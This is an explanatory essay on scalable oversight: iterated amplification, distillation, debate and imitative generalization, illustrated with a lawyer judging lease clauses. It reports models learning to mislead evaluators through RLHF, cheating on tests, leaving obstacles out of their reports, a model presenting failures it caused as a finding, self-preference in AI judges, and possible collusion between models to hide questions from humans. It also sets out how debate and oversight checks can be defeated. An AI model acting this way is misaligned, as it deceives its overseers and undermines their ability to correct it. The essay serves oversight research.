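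Keeping the transcripts is of limited help. In the second round, the new transcript has only X's "unfair", with no supporting steps. The old transcripts still exist, but they concern other clauses, and X's verdict depends a little on all of them. The developers could count how many contain a guess about exit fees and conclude that X's verdicts on such clauses are shaky in general, but they couldn't trace this verdict to a particular guess.

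### Facts stored as trees

Christiano hoped that amplification could produce a "comprehensible" model of the world, one that people understand because their own work made it good. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai said he didn't see how the model would remain comprehensible after distillation.

Christiano replied that the system would represent facts as "big trees of messages". A message is a short text with slots, and each slot points to another message. His example was a message about what the user cares about in different situations and what might change that, where every slot would point to a large subtree of supporting facts. For the lease, a message might read "[this firm] could bear [this fee], according to [source]", and the last slot would point to the message "I am guessing".

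Such trees soon become too big for a fast model to handle, so training also has to compress them. One network, the encoder, turns a tree into a short code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the tree from the code. The overseer judges how good the rebuilt copy is. X then works with the codes, and the overseer decodes them when she wants to supervise X.

However, compression loses detail, and the encoder learns to drop whatever the overseer doesn't expect to need. It would keep "I am guessing" only if she marked down copies that left it out. Unpacking also takes longer with each layer. If each code opens into a thousand messages, and each of those is a code from the round before, two layers contain a million messages and three contain a billion. At five seconds per message, she could read a thousand in about 83 minutes, but a million would take her 58 days without a break. She would have to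 open only the doubtful branches, and to find them she would need some sign of doubt near the top. Christiano himself thought it completely unclear whether the scheme was realistic.

Dai also asked whether, if a translation system consulted no outside database, the final model would be as opaque as one trained directly on pairs of sentences. The trees don't solve this problem, because they cover only the information that X stores in them. If X has absorbed the lawyer's sense of fairness into its weights, there is no code for her to unpack.

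### Which step was wrong?

If a customer sends back a bad translation from an ordinary neural network, gradient descent can adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, so nobody has to locate the fault. Dai asked what would correct such an error in amplification, where the judgments come from a person whom training doesn't change.

His difficult example was an overseer with a wrong concept of linguistics, which every copy of her would share. William Saunders agreed that rerunning the process with different random choices wouldn't help, but thought feedback on the finished translation might. Someone could start from a wrong word, find the step that produced it, see which of that step's inputs was wrong, and trace that input back the same way. Developers might have to design the tree to make this possible, just as programmers can write code that is easy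 to debug.

Dai then imagined translating a sentence with two possible meanings into a language that forces a choice between them. One large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, and another does the same for the second. If the system picks the wrong meaning, someone has to work out which of the many small judgments in those subtrees should change. A programmer with the same problem would look at the intermediate results and use her own feel for language to spot one that made no sense, but overseers who see only small pieces can't do that.

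Saunders suggested starting at the top-level question, where the right answer is now known, and working down. At each question, the overseer asks how the answers below it would have to change to make this answer more correct, then repeats this one level down. This resembles gradient descent, but he thought it might work better, because an overseer who understands a step can see more than which small changes would improve the result.

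Dai saw several difficulties. The fault might be in the step itself rather than in its inputs. Following only the most suspicious path could miss errors elsewhere, while following every path might take exponentially long. And a correct answer at one level doesn't always determine what the answers below it should have been. For example, if a clause counts as unfair only when the price can rise and leaving is expensive, and the correct verdict was "fair", either of those two findings could be wrong.

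Saunders had answers to most of these problems. If the system looks up its methods in a store of background knowledge, a faulty method is an input that someone can edit. A single pass visits each question once, so it takes about as much computation as answering the questions did. With ten subquestions per question and five levels below the top, there are 111,111 questions to visit. When several inputs might be at fault, the overseer can adjust them all and let later feedback repair any damage, which works well in ordinary networks. He admitted that this might work less well when answers are words instead of numbers. Trying every combination of changes would quickly become impractical, since twenty suspect answers with two options each give more than a million combinations.

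Christiano didn't expect to use a mechanism like this. When something went wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience and trust whatever part of the system uses that store to make decisions. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than an ordinary trained agent in the first place, not to correct them the way such an agent does. Dai asked what would happen if the overseer lacked a concept such as implicature, meaning what a speaker suggests without stating. The system would have to invent the concept, and if it could do that, it could presumably do science in general, so nobody could ever show that the scheme was hopeless by pointing to a task it couldn't do. Christiano replied that the system should use the ordinary agent's mechanism, which doesn't depend on doing science.

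His approach might well stop the system from repeating a mistake. But it wouldn't require anyone to learn which intuition had caused the mistake, so nobody would know where else the system relied on that intuition. Saunders's approach would reveal more, but it needs a tree. To get one after distillation, the developers would have to run the slow process again, and the tree's lowest answers would come from the current X.

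### Asking the model for its reasons

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so X might be able to supply the missing steps itself. This would help only if the written reasoning reflected how X reached the answer.

The latest evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning is least reliable where the model is most likely to be guessing. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness in the step from a model's reasoning to its answer. This step tended to be more unfaithful when the model was more uncertain about the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness had no consistent connection with whether the answer was right, so developers can't detect it by checking accuracy.

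*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers but does not require the text to describe how the model reached them. Because the description is fluent and plausible, people assume it is accurate.

In the worst cases, the reasoning behind an unfaithful answer looks responsible when read on its own. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested somewhat older models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source. In 65 per cent of its reasoning traces, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while about 81 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful.

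Readers may not recognise the important step even when it is in the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model from each step of its reasoning 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps that read almost alike raised the possibility of an error. The first changed nothing, but the second identified a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching the model's final answer rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Capable language models did better than a simple baseline at judging which steps mattered, but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

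Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran a test closer to the problem of the exit fee. They gave a forecasting model a question with several news articles, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23 per cent), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so nobody could have learned from it that the article had influenced the forecast.

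The same model disclosed planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model accepted and cited it on 81 per cent of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 per cent. By contrast, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments by Yanda Chen and others in which other reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. How much a model discloses evidently depends on the kind of influence. A lawyer's habit that X absorbed in training is not in the prompt, so X has no text to cite.

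### Learning the answer without the steps

Distillation trains a model to answer without taking the reasoning steps, which goes further than leaving the reasons out of the text. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the steps contribute by making a larger forecasting model answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On 67 per cent of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gives after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and the model's stated confidence was nearly the same either way.

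Developers could therefore drop this model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. They would also lose little information about where its forecasts came from, since the forecasts were mostly fixed before the model wrote anything. In the lawyer's consultation, however, her verdict came from combining several answers. If X learns to reach it in one step, it skips steps that the verdict depended on.

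Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied what happens to a model's confidence in a similar situation. In the training they examined, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra material, such as a worked demonstration, and the student learns to match the teacher while seeing only the question. Let x be the question and z the extra material. The student ought to report

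P(right | x)

but the teacher's confidence reflects

P(right | x, z)

Suppose the lawyer's team judges 95 per cent of clauses correctly when it can consult the bakery's accounts, and X judges 80 per cent correctly from the clause alone. If X copies the team's confidence along with its verdicts, X's confidence will be 15 points too high.

Their results partly bear this out. On a tool-use task, an eight-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B was already 97.1 per cent confident on average before this training, and 99.6 per cent afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training made overconfidence worse, but their own figures are less clear, because accuracy rose too and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed slightly. The clearer loss was in telling good answers from bad. Before training, a right answer had a 40 per cent chance of getting a strictly higher confidence than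 a wrong one. Afterwards the chance was 8.5 per cent, since the model was almost certain of everything. (The same measure improved in two of the other three combinations of model and task.)

They also found a remedy that takes fairly little computation. The student attempts each question several times, and eight attempts were enough. In the training example, the developers then replace the teacher's confidence with the share of attempts that succeeded. On the tool-use task, average confidence fell to 69.9 per cent, very close to the accuracy of 70.6 per cent. So a model can lose the steps and still keep a useful measure of doubt, as long as the developers include that doubt in its training examples. But they need some way to score the attempts, and X's agreement with itself wouldn't be enough.

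### Does confidence still mark the guesses?

A model that was less confident when it guessed would give the lawyer some of the warning she lost with the tree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes calibration worse, even when it improves accuracy. The paper also cites a finding that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That could matter in amplification, where a model may often have to judge answers from copies of itself.

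How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends largely on how it was trained. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several methods on seven tests and found that imitating examples kept confidence in line with accuracy, while reinforcement learning and preference training made models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), one model's average confidence rose from about 88 to over 98 per cent during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one explanation, "preference collapse", in which a model trained on raters' preferences concentrates on the answer they favour and gives too little weight to others that might be right. Christiano's plan begins with imitation and then relies mainly on reward, so X's confidence would probably be most informative early on, when its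 tasks are easiest to check anyway.

Reward doesn't have to have this effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. They stayed well calibrated with a Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence p and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected penalty is

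q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.30 if it claims certainty and 0.21 if it gives 70 per cent. But to apply the penalty, developers have to know whether the answer was right.

A student can also inherit a teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a student trained on its teacher's stated probabilities was much too confident. The researchers then trained a probe to predict the right answer from the teacher's internal activations, and used the probe's probabilities to train another student. That student was more accurate and better calibrated.

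| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: before training | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| After learning from a teacher with extra material | 99.6% | 67.6% |
| The same, with confidence set by the student's own success rate | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation*: teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student that learned from the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
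| Student that learned from the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% |

Good calibration can carry over too. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that well-calibrated image classifiers passed on both their accuracy and their calibration, using a method that trains the student on blends of images. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small, old language models on one answer per question, though the teacher could have given many. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, and giving them several answers per question helped. In another of their experiments, with the teacher's answers held fixed, the difference was negligible. For the lawyer, this is an argument for recording several independent verdicts on each clause, because a single verdict can't show that she would call a clause unfair only six times in ten.

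It is still unclear what would happen over many rounds with models that take long sequences of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports little testing so far of whether calibration carries over to smaller student agents.

If developers measured X's calibration against the lawyer's verdicts, even perfectly calibrated confidence would show only how likely she was to agree with X.

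### Looking inside the network

Developers could also look for the basis of an answer in X's internal activations. Sarfati and colleagues found that when removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, a probe inside the network still detected the direction of the change 78.5 per cent of the time. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how ideas develop through a network's layers to find where its written reasoning first becomes unfaithful.

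Finding the cause of an ordinary judgment is harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from models in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It could use one of three interpretability tools, which turn a network's activations into readable descriptions, but none improved its predictions.

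Similar tools had worked well in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. A planted quirk tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In an ordinary judgment, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to find the link between that cause and the behaviour. One tool's descriptions included such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. The lawyer's dislike of capital letters would probably be hard to find because a tool would show that the clause is in capitals and that the verdict is "unfair" without connecting the two.

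Asking X to explain itself might not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons.

The method that worked was editing the prompt, which cost one or two dollars per investigation. The developers could reprint a clause in lower case, or cut the exit fee to one month's charges, and see whether X's verdict changed. This would show that the verdict depends on the fee, but not whether anyone had checked how large a fee a bakery can afford.

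Even a better tool could not tell from the network alone which answers rested on intuition. If two firms trained identical copies of X on identical verdicts, with the same random choices, the resulting networks would have identical weights. This would be true even if an accountant had checked every judgment about exit fees at one firm, while at the other the lawyer had guessed and happened to match the accountant's findings. Only the firms' records could show which network had learned from guesses.

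## Which checks could catch a bad intuition before it is passed on?

The developers have the best chance of catching "heavy but bearable" before they train X on the verdict, while the guess is still in the transcript. Anyone with the bakery's accounts could check it in an afternoon. But a few thousand verdicts contain more guesses than an accountant could look into, and accounts can't show whether a clause is unfair. Researchers have proposed checks that take less work. Each compares a judgment with something else, and fails when that other thing is no more reliable than the judgment.

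| Check | What it compares the judgment with | How a bad judgment gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | A known answer | No test question resembles the case |
| Spot check | A slower, more careful answer | The slower answer repeats the mistake |
| Debate | The best objection an opponent can find | The opponent can't locate the flaw, or the judge shares it |
| Written rules | What readers find plausible | A bad rule sounds sensible, or nobody can write it down |
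| Second checker | Another model's or person's opinion | The checker learned the same mistake |

### Questions with known answers

In an outcome test, the developers ask X about cases whose results are already known and count how often it is right. They don't need a theory of where X's verdicts come from, but they have to assume that the test cases resemble the ones X will meet in use. If X misjudges a kind of clause that turns up once in a thousand, a random test of 300 clauses has a 74 per cent chance of including none of that kind. Developers can add unusual clauses to the test, but only of kinds that someone has thought of.

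Testing X alone also doesn't show whether a person working with X would notice its mistakes, and iterated amplification relies on her noticing them. Researchers study this with a method called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task where the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group does the task with the model's help, and the researchers score the results against the experts' answers. For example, bakery owners could judge clauses with help from X, and experienced contracts lawyers could grade their verdicts. If the owners did nearly as well as the lawyers, that would be some evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

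Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and others had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The people and the model did better together than either did alone.

Successes like this may not last as models improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right and its user knows the answers to half of the rest. She can raise the score to 90 per cent just by overruling the model when she knows better. If the next model gets 95 per cent right and she knows only a fifth of the remaining answers, she adds one percentage point. The oversight method may have contributed nothing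 in either case.

*Confirmation Bias* also reports two new experiments, in which participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The oversight methods gave no overall advantage. In one experiment, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

Sandwiching can't catch a mistake that the experts share. If every contracts lawyer wrongly believes that exit fees are bearable, they will mark the bakery owners down for doubting it. Sandwiching also works only where experts have answers, so developers have to hope that a method that succeeds there will also work on harder questions.

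### Answers that people approve of

When developers have no known answers to check against, they can ask people whether an answer looks right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and others showed how badly this check can fail in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Training rewarded any answer that won approval, including convincing wrong ones, so the models could learn to mislead people without being told to.

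The researchers could detect this because they had correct answers that the evaluators didn't see. A developer who had only the approval ratings would have concluded that the models were getting better. The same could happen with the lawyer's ratings of draft opinions, since she would probably prefer a draft that confidently explained why the fee was bearable to one that admitted to guessing.

Newer models cheat less on some tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the work it was meant to test. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra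 and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An overseer who reads such a report may not learn of those obstacles, much like the lawyer who sees only "unfair".

Developers should therefore keep some known-answer questions out of training altogether.

### An adversary that looks for weak answers

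Rechecking randomly chosen answers wastes most of the checker's time. If five answers in a thousand are bad, a lawyer who rechecks twenty at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing a bad one. Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict how good each of X's answers is.

In Hubinger's version of amplification, each question splits into two subquestions. The adversary scores the answers X would give to them. The process works through the subquestion whose answer scores worse, calling on the human where necessary, and uses X's quick answer for the other. The scores include a little randomness, so the process sometimes examines the answer that the adversary scored as better. If "Is the clause fair?" splits into what the supplier can do and whether the bakery could afford to leave, a good adversary would give the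 second answer the worse score. The lawyer would then have to ask how much cash the bakery keeps.

The adversary can also help after distillation. If developers expanded a verdict back into its tree of questions, a perfect adversary would point to the faulty branch at each split, so they wouldn't have to read the whole tree. In a tree with twenty levels of two-way splits and about a million answers at the bottom, they could reach a mistake in twenty choices.

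In the comments on Hubinger's post, another researcher suggested that the process should be able to examine neither, one or both of the subquestions, depending on how much the adversary trusts each of X's answers. This would avoid spending the lawyer's time on an easy one just because the other was even easier.

Hubinger reported no tests of the scheme and thought that other problems would still stop it from working. One model might become much stronger than the other. If both models had goals of their own, they might cooperate to keep the human from ever seeing a particular question.

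The adversary also needs examples of bad answers to learn from. If a bad answer is one that the human process would correct, the adversary learns to predict where X and that process disagree. X and the human process both accepted "heavy but bearable", so the adversary would learn that answers about exit fees are safe and would direct the lawyer's attention elsewhere. Developers could reduce this risk by having an accountant check a random sample of X's answers and training the adversary on the results. It might then learn that X's guesses about small firms' cash are often wrong, even though the lawyer never questioned them.

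### Two debaters and a judge

Debate gives an opposing AI system a reason to attack a guess that the lawyer would have let pass. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

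Suppose one debater says that the bakery could afford the exit fee. The other replies that the fee is more than the bakery had in the bank at any time last year. The first must then concede the figure or dispute it, and the judge can settle a dispute by looking at one page of the accounts. The debaters have narrowed their disagreement to something she can check, as debaters do with a single pixel in Christiano's image game.

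*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at Anthropic, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will eventually rest on something a person fully understood. The bank balance meets this standard. A debate about fairness may end with the two sides disagreeing about what a reasonable bakery owner would accept, leaving the judge with only her own intuition.

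The original theory of debate showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially longer than anything she could read. The proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. This assumption mattered a great deal when people tried debating.

### Flaws that nobody can find

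*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. The researchers countered several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, a debater who made an ambiguous statement could later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement, that didn't know how the debate had continued.

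Researchers studying debate couldn't fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the wrong step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater says it is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, and cites a reliable test that doesn't require finding them. The dishonest debater says it has no factors below some number N and none above N. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048. If she picks one, the dishonest debater can split that range in two as well, and so on.

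Suppose a dishonest argument has a thousand steps and only one is false. A judge who checks twenty at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, she sees twenty correct steps, just as she would in an honest argument. One debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the other says there probably isn't.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano give a method that starts with any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues for the claim, treats it as settled, and then picks another. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. He has then almost certainly assumed something false, which he can use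 to defend the answer, but he can honestly say he doesn't know which claim it is.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two honest examples already had about thirty steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. To end up favouring the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

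This is particularly bad for expert intuition. Experts often have good reason to be 90 per cent confident of an answer, perhaps from having seen many cases, without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. If the honest debater has to defend that confidence step by step, she may produce a long argument that has little to do with how she reached her answer, and may be unable to find a mistake in it or in her opponent's. So a sound intuition can lose the debate, or an unsound one can go undetected because the argument for it is too large to search.

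Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could still trust an argument if it was small enough to search or would remain valid despite a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions had no such argument.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. It earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one. The error is the difference between the estimator's earlier and later probabilities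 or, in the last round, between its probabilities and a human's answer.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which one it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. It can also reject the overall claim, because it expects one of the ten to be false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same tactic within that subclaim, the next error is at most about 0.01, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

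This works against honest provers too if their arguments are fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues need an assumption about stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

The lawyer's verdict depends on two findings, that the price can rise and that leaving is expensive. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 2. An argument that needs fifty separate steps has a ρ of 50, so if each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the conclusion could be wrong half the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if two-thirds of a large number of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong before that claim changed.

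When an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer all the subclaims correctly, it can guarantee an expected reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/16 if ρ is 2, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. A fragile argument gives training very little to reward, even if it is correct.

The estimator can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. Instability therefore makes the method less useful rather than less safe, because the method rejects what it can't verify. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on its cost rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among its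 co-authors found and fixed it.)

An intuition that isn't broken down into subclaims would fail this test. If a mathematician says only that a conjecture feels true, the prover has no subclaims to offer. But an expert's track record could sometimes serve as a stable argument. If thousands of a lawyer's verdicts on similar clauses had turned out to be right, a few mistakes in the records would hardly change the conclusion that she is usually right. The debaters could then argue about whether the new clause was similar to the earlier ones.

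These are theorems about an idealised game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models acted as debaters and judges. Those experiments showed some positive signs, but they used standard question sets, where researchers could check which debater was right.

### When the judge is the one who is wrong

The proofs treat the human's final answer as correct. If the lawyer wrongly thinks an exit fee of six months' charges is bearable, and she is the judge or advises the judge, even perfect debaters may confirm her mistake. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers the weaker assumption that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

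Irving's method gives extra power to Bob, the debater trying to refute a claim. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes. Alice, the other debater, must still defend her claim. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win only if her argument would hold up under any set of mistakes of that size.

This could catch the guess about the exit fee. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and one question in a thousand is about exit fees. Bob can then replace every answer the lawyer would give about exit fees, so Alice can't win by appealing to the lawyer's sense of what firms can afford. She needs support from answers to other questions, such as what the bakery's bank statements show.

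But Bob could do the same to any specialised subject. A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that only a tiny fraction of possible questions may be relevant to a particular case. If so, Bob can use his whole allowance on those questions, and Alice might be unable to establish a true claim that depends on rare expertise. A method strict enough to stop an unchecked intuition could also stop most good ones.

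The value of ε also depends on which questions the lawyer is asked. She might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions clients normally ask her, but debaters trained to win could steer arguments towards those questions. If half of the questions that reached her were ones she gets wrong, she would be wrong half the time. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, so they could test her on those instead of ordinary ones.

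Someone would still have to measure how often she is wrong. One suggestion in the comments was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, then see how often they reach a different answer. Another was to raise ε until the AI system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second would base the safety margin on what still allows useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

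A person's mistake can also affect several subclaims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If five claims about the bakery all depend on the lawyer's belief that small firms keep plenty of cash, a judge who counts them as five separate reasons will be far too confident.

### Putting the intuition into words

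Barnes and Christiano thought that a model can know things by reasoning through steps or by generalising from data. Debate is suited to the first kind. For the second, they mentioned learning the prior, an approach Christiano described in 2020. Barnes later described it under the name imitative generalization, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) she discussed how it could supplement debate.

Ordinary training adjusts a network until it predicts the lawyer's verdicts, and nobody chooses how the network will treat new clauses. Learning the prior instead searches for a text, z, that would help a person predict those verdicts. The text might be a list of rules about what makes a clause unfair. The developers look for the z that maximizes

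log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here xᵢ is a clause and yᵢ is the lawyer's verdict on it. P(z) is how plausible people find the text z before they see the verdicts, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely they would consider that verdict if they believed z. In practice, models would learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because people couldn't evaluate so many texts and clauses themselves. The final model then judges a new clause as a person who had read z would.

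For example, one text might contain a rule that clauses in capitals are unfair, and another a rule that clauses are unfair if they combine rising charges with expensive exits. Each text gives 95 per cent odds for its predictions. On 200 clauses, the text about capitals is right 190 times and the other is right 188 times. The two extra hits favour it by

(0.95 / 0.05)² = 361 to 1

A reader who thinks the rule about exits is more than 361 times as plausible as the rule about capital letters will still prefer it. Most people probably would, because they know that capital letters don't make a term unfair. When an ordinary network is trained on the same verdicts, there is no reader who could reject the rule about capital letters.

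If the lawyer really dislikes capitals, a bigger sample could overcome the reader's doubt about the rule. With 2,000 clauses and the same rates, the rule about capitals would have twenty extra hits, enough to outweigh any reasonable doubt. But the text would then state the rule in plain words, which would make the bias much easier for the developers to catch. They could ask the lawyer about it, then remove the rule or train X on what she says after reconsidering.

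The hope depends on whether the skill can be written down. Research on neonatal nurses is a good precedent, because it turned much of an unexplained skill into a list of cues that other nurses could learn. But a cyclist could read many pages about balance and still fall off. The lawyer can easily write down a rule such as "consider whether the firm could afford to leave", but her sense of how a particular supplier is likely to use its power may depend on thousands of small details.

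A longer text would hold more, but people couldn't read it. A network with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about as much space as 16,000 one-megabyte books, which would take almost 44 years to read at one a day. Most of that network would have nothing to do with leases, but even a small part could be far too much to read. Christiano's solution was to have models help people consult a very large text, using amplification or debate. A check on the intuitions these methods pass on would then depend on the methods themselves.

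The search could also find a text that people rate as plausible because it is well written, for much the same reason that training on approval produced convincing wrong answers. A rule such as "established businesses can usually absorb an exit fee of six months" sounds reasonable and would put the lawyer's mistake into z. Readers can reject rules that seem absurd, but have no particular reason to reject a rule that matches their own prejudices.

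Even if z is incomplete, developers could train one model to follow it and another directly on the lawyer's verdicts, then compare them on new clauses. If the first agreed with her 88 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent, the seven-point difference would suggest how much of her judgment, good or bad, was missing from the text. An accountant or another lawyer could start by checking the clauses on which the two models disagreed. This would help them find verdicts that depended on something nobody had written down, though it wouldn't reveal who was right.

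### A second opinion

The remaining option is to have a second checker review X's work. If the checker makes different mistakes from X, it can catch errors that X would miss. Developers would like this checker to be another model, since models are cheap to run and can read every verdict.

A copy of X would be a poor checker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. In amplification, this preference would do the most harm when a person corrects a model. The lawyer might change X's answer to say that the bakery couldn't afford to leave, and a copy of X comparing the two versions might choose the original.

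In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake that needs an outside reader to catch it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of runs couldn't return any answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, but its own setup had caused them. A checker that read only the report would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

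*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how much models favor their own answers to medical questions. Eight models answered each question and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did. Every model did this, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the preference, so hiding which model wrote each answer probably wouldn't remove it.

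Other results are less consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent favouritism is uncertainty, because a model that can't solve a problem also has trouble recognising a correct solution. When the researchers controlled for this by comparing models of similar ability, the measured preference fell by almost 99 per cent on a mathematics test, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference on a broader multiple-choice test.

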